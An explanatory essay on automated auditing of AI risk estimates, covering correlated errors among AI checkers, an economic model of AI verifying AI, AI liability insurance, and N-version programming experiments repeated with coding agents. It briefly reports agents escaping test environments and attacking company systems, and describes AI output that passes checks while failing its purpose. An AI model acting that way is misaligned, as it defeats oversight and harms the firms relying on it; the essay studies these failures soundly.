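# Automated Auditing of Automated Risk Estimates in a Fully Automated Economy

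## Risk estimates and what it takes to check one

An automated audit of an automated risk estimate is one machine's check of another machine's figure for how likely a harm is, or how much it would cost. Suppose an insurer uses software to price coverage for a warehouse where robots do all the work. The software puts the chance that a fire destroys the building in a given year at 1 in 10,000 and the loss at $50 million. The insurer therefore expects to pay out $5,000 a year on average, and charges somewhat more than that. A second system reviews the price before the insurer offers the policy. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the premium should be about ten times higher. If the review also misses the error, it won't show up in the insurer's accounts until a warehouse burns.

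The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a *risk estimate*: a stated probability of a harm, or a distribution of possible losses, that someone acts on. An *audit* is an examination of an estimate by a party that didn't make it, ending in a reported judgement. The *checker* is the system or person that performs the audit. *Ground truth* is the actual outcome or correct answer used to score an estimate. Here it is the record of fires over enough warehouses and years to yield a rate.

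Parts of this arrangement already exist. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent reads a commercial insurance application and drafts a recommendation to accept, decline or refer it. A second agent, told to act as a skeptical internal reviewer, lists the problems in the draft. The first agent revises the draft once, and a human underwriter makes the binding decision. Both agents run on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 500 test cases, the second agent's review raised accuracy from 92% to 96%, and the number of risky applications the system would have wrongly accepted fell from 18 to 5.

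The ground truth in that test was the consensus of experienced underwriters, so the human baseline scored 100% by definition. The test therefore measures how well the agents reproduce expert judgement. If underwriters as a group underrate some hazard, an agent that underrates it in the same way is still marked correct.

The insurer AIG has similar plans on a commercial scale. Its chief executive, Peter Zaffino, described agents that advise underwriters and challenge their decisions (Insurance Journal, *AIG’s Zaffino*, 2026). By May 2026 the company was testing multi-agent systems. In this design, one agent could evaluate risk against AIG's guidelines and another could compare the price with AIG's portfolio targets, while staff watch and can step in (Musselwhite, *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution*, 2026).

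In both cases a person still decides. In a *fully automated economy*, machines do all production, including estimating and checking risks. Economic theory can treat this as a limit. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that become ever more productive as data accumulates, and defines full automation as the share of automated tasks approaching 1. In this model, the share always approaches 1 in the long run if tasks complement one another, meaning that more of one does not easily make up for less of another. The result gives no date.

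The economy of late 2026 is far from fully automated. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by human evaluators. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that later model. Scores have risen very quickly, but the best agent still falls below the professional's standard on more than half of the projects, and the index covers only freelance work that can be delivered remotely.

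The research group Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own staff's tasks, and the best two scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later covered six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Three ways to check an estimate

A checker can score the estimate against outcomes, which for the warehouse means counting fires. It can make a second estimate from its own data and method, then compare the two numbers. Or it can look for mistakes in the data and reasoning behind the original estimate.

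The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, describes all three for the statistical models that banks use to produce quantitative estimates. It calls them "outcomes analysis", "benchmarking to other models" and an assessment of "conceptual soundness". It also describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts with the competence, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed. It advises banks to assess risk across models as well, because shared assumptions, data or methods could make several of them wrong at once. The guidance is advisory, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, so a bank that has one AI agent review another's estimate must work out its own controls.

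Scoring estimates against outcomes can expose a mistake that every system involved has made, because outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion. Recomputing an estimate may take only minutes, but it is informative only if the second calculation could have produced a different result. If both systems use the same fire database, and it omits fires in automated buildings, the two numbers may agree and both be too low. Examining the data could reveal the omission, but it also exposes the checker to the original argument, which may lead it to make the same error. If the checker is a person, the examination also takes scarce expert time. Roy and Singh's critic uses this third method and sees both the draft and its reasoning.

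### Why outcomes arrive late

Comparing risk estimates with outcomes would settle most disputes if the harms were frequent. When a harm is rare, the checker mostly observes no failures and has to decide what that shows about the failure rate. The usual method is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/n when no failure occurs in n independent trials.

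If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would make a record without failures even less likely. For small p, the bound is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

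To support a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the insurer needs about 30,000 failure-free system-years. That takes 30 years if it insures 1,000 warehouses and 300 years if it insures 100. The warehouses would also have to stay much as they are, since a major change to the control software makes the old record a poor guide to the new system. The trials have to be independent as well. If a thousand warehouses run the same software and one faulty update could make them all fail on the same night, they are closer to a single trial than to a thousand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises a further question that applies outside medicine too, which is how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. A warehouse's log may show no fires only because nobody recorded the small ones.

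Meanwhile, the wrong estimate can go undetected. Suppose again that the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and that the insurer covers 100 warehouses. The insurer then has a 37% chance of going ten years without a fire. Even one fire would not refute the estimate of 1 in 10,000, because if that estimate were correct, there would still be nearly a 10% chance of at least one fire in 1,000 warehouse-years.

The insurer can shorten the wait by scoring estimates of a more common event, such as small fires that the sprinklers put out. But then it needs an estimate of how often a small fire becomes a large one, and data on that are just as scarce. For rare harms, a checker therefore has to rely mostly on recomputing the estimate and examining the reasoning behind it. Both methods work only to the extent that the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

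### How much a second checker adds

A *shared error* is a mistake that two or more systems make on the same case, so comparing their answers does not reveal it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that two systems can agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake, and their agreement alone does not show which.

The size of the problem depends on how often each checker fails and on how far the failures overlap. Call an error in an estimate a fault if it is large enough to change a decision, like the 1 in 10,000 that should have been 1 in 1,000. Let two checkers miss a fault with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Their *error correlation*, r, is a number that says how far they err on the same cases: 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The chance that both miss is

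p₁p₂ + r √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

The first term is what independence would give. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. (A yes-or-no event with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)).)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If r is 0.4, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.6%, so 4.6% get past both. The second checker catches 90% of the faults that the first one misses in the independent case, but only 54% in the correlated case. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of about 0.25 to 0.42 between pairs of language models, so 0.4 is realistic for AI systems.

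The same formula also covers the system that made the estimate. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) counts the audited system as one of the two parties, so p₁ is the chance that the system misses a fault in its own work, and p₂ is the chance that the auditor also misses it.

When the two miss rates differ, r cannot reach 1, because the two checkers cannot both miss a fault more often than the better one does. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, both miss 0.5% of faults if their errors are independent and 5% at worst, which caps r at about 0.69. A less correlated checker is not always the better choice. Replacing the second of the two 10% checkers with one whose correlation is only 0.2 but which misses 20% of faults lowers the joint miss rate only from 4.6% to 4.4%. Gorbett and colleagues warn that diversity can lose more in accuracy than it gains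 in independence.

Adding more checkers runs into a ceiling. If every pair among n equally good checkers has error correlation r, their *effective number*, meaning how many independent checkers would give as much information, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey sampling, and Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to AI auditors. If n verdicts are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of a single verdict divided by n. A correlation of r between verdicts multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r. As n grows, the effective number of independent verdicts approaches 1/r.

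| Error correlation r | Both of two checkers miss (10% each) | Effective number of 10 checkers | Effective number of 100 checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.4, going from ten checkers to a hundred helps very little. The effective number in the last two columns describes how much averaging the verdicts helps, not the chance that all ten checkers miss the same fault. That chance depends on how misses cluster in larger groups as well as in pairs.

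### Where shared error comes from

Measuring an error correlation does not explain it. The cause matters because a fix that removes one kind of shared error may not remove another. The correlations of interest here come from three sources: hard problems, shared components and shared incentives.

Some faults are so hard to see that even checkers with nothing else in common will all miss them. If no warehouse of this design has ever burned, every estimator has to extrapolate from older buildings, and they may well all err in the same direction. The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem when it tried to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on four older models until the judge's overall pass rate matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge then passed far too many projects from two newer models. It passed 17.9% for GPT-5.5, where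 humans accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, where humans accepted 8.33%.

Center for AI Safety researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of judging. To judge a project properly, an AI has to open the files in professional software and operate it competently, which the AI workers are also bad at. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the model to catch this. The AI judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, but that would be of little use to an insurer, since a premium depends on the absolute rate.

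Shared components are parts that both systems rely on, such as a language model, a data set or a software tool. Roy and Singh's two agents share a model and the same retrieved passages of the insurer's underwriting manual, so an error in the manual could mislead both. Replacing a shared component removes that source of correlated errors, but probably not all of the correlation. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the error correlation falls to zero once two systems share nothing, but they state that this is an assumption, since reviewers with no common component still miss the same hard inputs.

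Incentives work differently, because the checker may see the fault and still not report it. An insurer earns nothing on a policy it fails to sell, so a checker that the insurer pays, or trains on its own managers' approval, may do better by passing the price. In the joint-miss formula, a fault that the checker notices but leaves out of its report still counts as a miss. The Federal Reserve guidance touches on this problem when it mentions conflicts of interest between the group that develops a model and the group that validates it. Using a checker built on another company's model would not help if the sales department still chose the checker.

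## An economic model in which AI is used to verify AI

A firm may also use AI to check work because human checkers cost too much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this choice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) In the model, AI agents become so cheap that human time to verify their work becomes the scarce resource. Firms then use AI to verify AI, and some work appears verified when it isn't.

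### The cost of doing work and the cost of verifying it

The model orders all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest and numbers them from 0 to 1. Having a machine do task i costs

c_A(i) = i / K

where K combines computing power with the knowledge that agents can draw on. Having a person verify the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / E

Here w is the wage, E is the stock of human experience, and t(i) is the feedback latency, the time until the true outcome appears. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, while a bad venture investment may take years to fail. A long latency makes verification expensive even if reading the work takes an hour, because the verifier remains responsible until the outcome is clear. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some outcomes.

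More computing power keeps lowering the first cost. The second falls only if people gain experience or outcomes arrive sooner. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to shrink. People gain it through hands-on work and simulated practice, and lose it at a steady rate. When agents take over the routine jobs in which juniors used to learn, fewer people become able to verify the agents. Experts who correct an agent's work also produce training data that helps automate their own jobs.

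A firm automates a task if the machine cost is below the wage. It pays for verification if that costs less than a budget B, the most it is willing to spend on checking. These two thresholds create four regimes of work:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

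The *verifiable share* is the fraction of the agents' work that falls in the Safe Industrial Zone. Firms also deploy agents in the Runaway Risk Zone, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. MIT Sloan's summary of the paper gives the example of AI-written code, which companies often ship even though there is too much of it for anyone to review line by line. The warehouse fire estimate also belongs in this zone, because software produces it in seconds but the ground truth takes decades to accumulate.

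### What changes when AI does the verifying

If a firm can use either a person or a machine as the checker, it pays the cheaper of the two costs:

c*(i) = min( w × t(i) / E, ξ / K )

A check requires an amount of computation ξ. As K grows, the machine cost ξ/K falls toward zero and eventually drops below both the human cost and the budget B. The firm then moves tasks from the Runaway Risk Zone to the Safe Industrial Zone in its records, though the tasks themselves have not changed.

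The machine cost leaves out feedback latency. A person's approval of the fire estimate is expensive because it takes so long to find out whether the estimate was right. A machine's approval costs no more for the fire estimate than for a line of code, even though the wait is just as long. Taken literally, the formula gives every task the same machine cost, so all of the agents' work would count as verified as soon as ξ/K fell below B.

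The model's other moving part is alignment, τ, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the agents' work matches what people want. It changes over time at the rate

(1 − τ)T − τηG

T is the human time spent on steering and verifying agents. G is the gap between the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to verify, or zero if the second share is larger. The parameter η sets how fast alignment decays for a given gap. Human effort restores alignment and the gap erodes it, so alignment settles at T/(T + ηG).

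To model AI verifying AI, Catalini and colleagues multiply η by a "correlation penalty", κ, which they assume is much greater than 1. They include the penalty because a checker trained on the same data as the agent is likely to accept the agent's plausible falsehoods. The measured verifiable share can therefore look stable, or even rise, while true alignment falls.

The damage appears in the model as hidden misdirected output, which passes its tests and uses real resources but does not do what people wanted:

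hidden output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent labour

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a firm's agents do 1,000 units of work, alignment is 0.8, and people can verify half of the work. The firm then adds AI checkers, which raise the measured verifiable share to 0.9. The true share rises only to 0.6, because the checkers miss most of the faults in the work they newly cover.

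| Case | Alignment | Verifiable share | Hidden output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human verifiers only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 |
| AI checkers added, as the firm measures it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 |
| AI checkers added, true share | 0.8 | 0.6 | 80 |
| AI checkers added, true share, alignment falls | 0.5 | 0.6 | 200 |

The firm's records show an 80% drop in hidden output. If alignment stays at 0.8, the actual drop is 20%, so the AI checkers still help. Hidden output rises above its original level only if alignment falls below 0.75.

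Hidden output can also rise because the firm trusts the measured share. Catalini and colleagues propose capping agent labour so that hidden output stays within a risk budget. With a budget of 100, a firm relying on the measured share of 0.9 could expand from 1,000 units of agent labour to 5,000. True hidden output would then be 0.2 × 0.4 × 5,000, or 400, even with no change in alignment.

The true share lags further behind when the checkers catch fewer faults. In the illustration, they catch a quarter of the faults in the newly covered work. In the earlier example of two checkers with an error correlation of 0.4, the second caught 54% of the faults the first missed. If the checkers in the illustration matched that rate, the true share would reach about 0.72.

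### Why firms check too little

In the model, a firm chooses its checking budget to minimise the cost of checking plus the liability it expects to pay for hidden output. It keeps spending until another dollar of checking saves only a dollar of liability. If the firm pays for none of the damage, checking saves it nothing, so it spends the minimum. If it pays for a tenth of the damage, it stops once another dollar of checking prevents less than $10 of harm.

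One firm's checking also produces tools and precedents that other firms can use for free, which gives each firm another reason to let others pay for checking. If buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, they won't pay extra for checked work, so careful sellers lose business to cheaper ones.

Catalini and colleagues would hold firms strictly liable, even without proof of negligence, and require them to carry insurance and keep audit trails. Insurers would charge more to cover poorly checked agents, giving the agents' owners a reason to check them better. Sellers would then compete on their ability to guarantee results, which takes enough capital to cover failures and enough data to predict them.

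The blog post *Theory Slop*, drafted with AI assistance, objects that lawyers, doctors and engineers are already accountable for the work they sign, so it would be irrational for them to leave it unverified. The model allows for this, because its firms hire expert verifiers where liability is high, as in healthcare and finance, and skip them where harm is diffuse or the law is weakly enforced.

Liability changes what a firm wants to know without providing the answer. In the illustration, a fully liable firm that trusted its measured share would still budget for 20 units of hidden output until the claims came in.

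### Insurance for AI agents in 2026

Some insurers now sell cover for AI failures, while others are removing it from their ordinary policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. Many other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

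Cyber insurers have a related problem because they wrote their policies with human attackers in mind. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. The review follows disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies' systems without direct human instruction, though with no reported damage. Armilla AI, Munich Re, through aiSure, and AXA XL already sell cover for specific AI failures, such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised.

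The insurer Cowbell has announced a standalone policy for US businesses that use AI agents, available from January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) says the events that trigger it include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, or producing inaccurate or unsafe output. The policy may pay to investigate the incident, correct the output and replace money the agent sent to the wrong place. It may also cover claims for property damage caused by relying on AI output, which could matter to a warehouse owner who trusted an AI's estimate of fire risk.

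Some companies want to check AI agents as well as insure them. The startup Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a technical standard for agents with audits and insurance. Its founders explain how they price the risk in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host invested in the company.

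The founders say past losses are of little use because AI changes too fast and insurers never see many of the small losses. AIUC therefore attacks a product in tests, and insurers enter the frequency and severity of the failures into their pricing models. In the first round, up to 25% of certain kinds of attack succeed. After the developer adds safeguards, that rate often drops by 90%.

To convert a test failure rate into an expected loss and set a premium, the insurer also has to estimate how often such attacks will happen and how much each successful one will cost. The improvement may not carry over to new attacks. The host cited research in which human attackers eventually got past every defence. To address this, AIUC updates its tests and repeats them every quarter.

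### Who checks the insurer's estimate?

In the model, the underwriters who take on liability are human experts. If the insurer is automated too, its premium depends on another AI system's risk estimate. For rare harms, that estimate has a very long feedback latency, so it belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone along with the insured work. A reinsurer, which sells insurance to insurers, could check the premium. But a reinsurer that used a similar AI model or the same test results could easily make the same mistake.

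The insurer risks its own money. AIUC's founders cite this to explain how they will avoid repeating the mistakes of the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bonds that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's payments from insurers will depend on the profit from the policies, so large losses will cut its income. However, developers still pay for the audits, which leaves a conflict of interest.

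Tying pay to profit works best when losses are frequent. The insurer with 100 warehouses, whose fire estimate is ten times too low, has a 90% chance of seeing no fire in a given year. In most years, an estimator paid from profits would collect full pay despite the mistake, and the low price would attract more customers. Insurance ensures that somebody eventually pays for the error, but it does not help anyone find the error sooner.

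Very large losses weaken the incentive further, because an insurer has little reason to carefully estimate losses it will never have to pay. The founders point to US nuclear power, where operators must carry insurance but the government covers damage above a cap, which they put at $15 billion. They expect AI insurance to need caps as well.

### How much rests on assumptions

Catalini and colleagues assume the correlation penalty, κ, rather than estimate it. Researchers have measured correlated errors among language models, but those measurements can't be used directly as values of κ, because κ multiplies the speed at which alignment decays.

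The result also depends on whether the alignment equation uses the measured gap or the true gap. Continuing the illustration, suppose that agents can do every task cheaply, T is 0.2 and η is 0.1. With only human verifiers, the gap is 0.5 and alignment settles at 0.8. AI checkers reduce the measured gap to 0.1 and the true gap to 0.4. If decay depends on the measured gap, alignment falls only if κ is above 5. If it depends on the true gap, alignment falls for any κ above 1.25, and a κ of 5 lowers it to 0.5, as in the table. The argument is much stronger with the true gap, which a firm cannot observe directly.

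The comparison with human verification is another difficulty. In the Runaway Risk Zone the firm was never going to pay a person to check, so the realistic alternative to an AI checker is no checker. A checker with correlated errors still catches some faults, but using one makes matters worse if it leads firms to deploy more agents or displaces people who would have caught more. *Theory Slop* adds that evidence about models trained on AI-generated data does not show what happens when models verify each other's work. This objection is fair, since the paper moves from one to the other with little argument.

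In *Import AI 447*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) likes the paper's ideas but suspects that much of its economic theory is there for show. Clark does not single out an equation, but the paper's treatment of wages supports the criticism. The core model fixes the wage, so a loss of experience makes verification more expensive. In a later extension, expert wages rise more than proportionally with experience, so the same cost formula makes verification cheaper when experience is lost. Whether the decline of junior jobs raises verification costs therefore depends on how wages respond, and the model does not solve for wages.

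Catalini and colleagues contrast their model with one by Pascual Restrepo, in which machines eventually do every task essential for growth. Output then grows with computing power, and labour's share of income approaches zero. If verification is one of those essential tasks, its scarcity is temporary. They also cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects tasks without objective measures of success to be hard to automate. If Acemoglu is right, firms will leave many hard-to-verify tasks to people and the Runaway Risk Zone will stay small. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate such tasks anyway, because an agent can do well on a short-term proxy long before the real outcome is known.

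### When no human verifier is left

The paper calls the human advantage in unfamiliar situations provisional. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini expects machines to match this kind of intuition in less than a decade. *Theory Slop* argues that this is a contradiction, because an AI with such good judgement would not need people to verify its work. But two very capable systems can still miss the same errors.

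The model as it stands cannot describe a fully automated economy. Its production function multiplies measurable work by human steering and verification, so output is zero when humans do neither. The alignment equation still gives a result. Alignment decays steadily, because the model assumes that only human time can restore it. With η at 0.1 and the gap at its maximum of 1, alignment halves about every seven periods, or every 1.4 periods if κ is 5.

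If the model were adapted to a fully automated economy, machine checkers could also restore alignment, to the extent that they catch faults the other agents miss. Human hours would no longer limit verification, but shared error and feedback latency would remain. The latency is close to zero for a mathematical proof, because a computer can check each step immediately, but for the warehouse it depends on how fast the fire record accumulates, which more computing power does not change. A simulation could replace some of that record, but only if it modelled fires correctly, and that would need checking too.

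Catalini's proposals in Farsight include standardised incident reports and shared records of failures and near misses. These are meant to help human verifiers, but machine checkers would need the records just as much to catch the errors they share.

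## The Knight and Leveson experiment on independently written programs

In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI checkers miss the agents' errors because both were trained on the same data. But systems can share errors even if their makers never met and used no common parts. Software engineers learned this in the 1980s from *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program for the same task. Every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. With three versions, the vote fails only if at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, that happens on about three inputs in a million.

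Some advocates of multi-version programming expected so much from it that they proposed to economise on how programs were written and tested. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a suggestion to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Another proposal was to run two versions on a large number of test cases and accept the output as correct wherever they agreed. An auditor who recomputes a risk estimate and approves it because the two numbers match also assumes that the two calculations fail independently. Airbus already used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

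### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption. Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, and the run counts as a failure if any of them is wrong.

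The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a "gold" program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

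Six of the programs never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If failures were independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The gap is wider for larger groups. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, including two on which eight failed, when the individual failure rates would imply fewer than one such input under independence.

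The statistical test uses each version's failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇. If failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). A similar formula gives the chance that exactly one fails, and subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. Over a million inputs, the number on which two or more versions fail should then have a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was 100.5 standard deviations above the mean expected under independence, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

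The students' common background does not easily explain this, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Many of these faults were subtle. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer handled only one of the two cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

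Knight and Leveson's tables imply that two versions picked at random both failed on about 13 inputs in a million. The joint-miss formula gives about 0.5 in a million if the error correlation r is 0, and an r of only about 0.018 accounts for the difference. Such a small correlation would hardly matter for two checkers that each miss 10% of faults, as it would raise the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.16%. It matters here because each version fails so rarely that the independent term, p², is close to zero. Still, when one version failed, a second one gave the right answer about 98% of the time.

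### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this should be expected even if the programmers have no influence on each other at all. Let d(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. A high d(x) means that many programmers would get this input wrong. If two versions come from separate authors, both fail on x with probability d(x)². To get the overall chance of a joint failure, average this over all the inputs X that the system may receive:

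P(both fail) = E[d(X)²] = (E[d(X)])² + Var(d(X))

The squared mean is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications, and positive otherwise. When it is positive, two separately written programs will fail together more often than independence predicts.

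Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with d = 0.5, and that no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is a hundred times higher. When one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other version has a 50% chance of failing too. The error correlation is about 0.5, even though the two programmers shared only the problem.

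The failure rate also depends on how the versions are combined. In the example, a majority vote never improves on a single version. Each version is right half the time on a hard input, so the majority is too, and the vote fails on 0.5% of inputs however many versions it has. If d were 0.6 on the hard inputs, adding versions would make the vote fail more often. With d at 0.5, a system that needs only one version to be right fails on 0.25% of inputs with two versions and 0.125% with three.

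An insurer could hold back a price when any one checker objects, or only when a majority do. Under the first rule, each new checker catches some of the faults the others missed, but it also raises more false alarms. Under the second, extra checkers may not help catch the hardest faults and may only make a wrong estimate look better supported.

Even moderate differences in difficulty between inputs can increase the number of versions needed for a given reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no more than 10% of programmers' versions fail on any given input, and the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With coincident errors included, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions.

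### Making the versions differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws all versions from the same pool of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the chance of a joint failure is

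P(both fail) = E[d_A(X)] E[d_B(X)] + Cov(d_A(X), d_B(X))

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose versions written with method A can fail only on one 1% of inputs, and versions written with method B only on a different 1%, again with d = 0.5. Each version still fails on 0.5% of inputs, but the two never fail together, whereas versions that failed independently sometimes would.

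In practice, nobody can count on this. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the review calls rather contrived. Even when methods A and B tend to fail on different inputs, two versions made with A may be safer than one of each if B fails much more often overall.

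### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that a class project with no prescribed development method did not test N-version programming as UCLA practised it, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. The problem was also small, with a six-page specification, and they thought this left little room for programs to differ. In a later UCLA experiment with six versions, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of them was identical.

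Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the UCLA group should have counted failures instead of faults. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA papers contained no test of independence. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and those programs failed less often than the programs in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left its programmers fewer choices that could make their programs differ.

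Their best evidence was a NASA experiment in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. The analysis, in which Kelly took part, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This is strong evidence against the idea that a sloppy process produced the original result. All these university experiments used students, so they don't show whether programs written by professionals working on large systems would also fail together. The development process may still affect how much the failures overlap. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training and stable specifications greatly reduced coincident failures.

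Knight and Leveson claimed less than their reputation suggests. They rejected, for one application, the assumption that versions fail independently, and they advised against relying on it where lives were at stake, but they did not call redundancy useless. In their own data, majority votes among three versions failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, about a seventeenth of the rate for single versions. Littlewood and colleagues found that systems with several versions were more reliable on average in every controlled experiment they knew of. Reliability varied widely, however, and some of Knight and Leveson's three-version systems were less reliable than some of the single programs.

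### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

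Changing the language or the vendor often did not prevent shared failures. When two programs in different languages each failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs more than half the time. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues trace some other failures to an ambiguity in how the specification describes angles. Knight and Leveson had not blamed the specification for any of the shared faults in their experiment. If a specification can mislead several AI programmers in the same way, so can the written instructions that an insurer gives to all its checkers.

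Voting among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. Voting helped much less with shared mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the improvement expected from independence. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming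 language or prompt.

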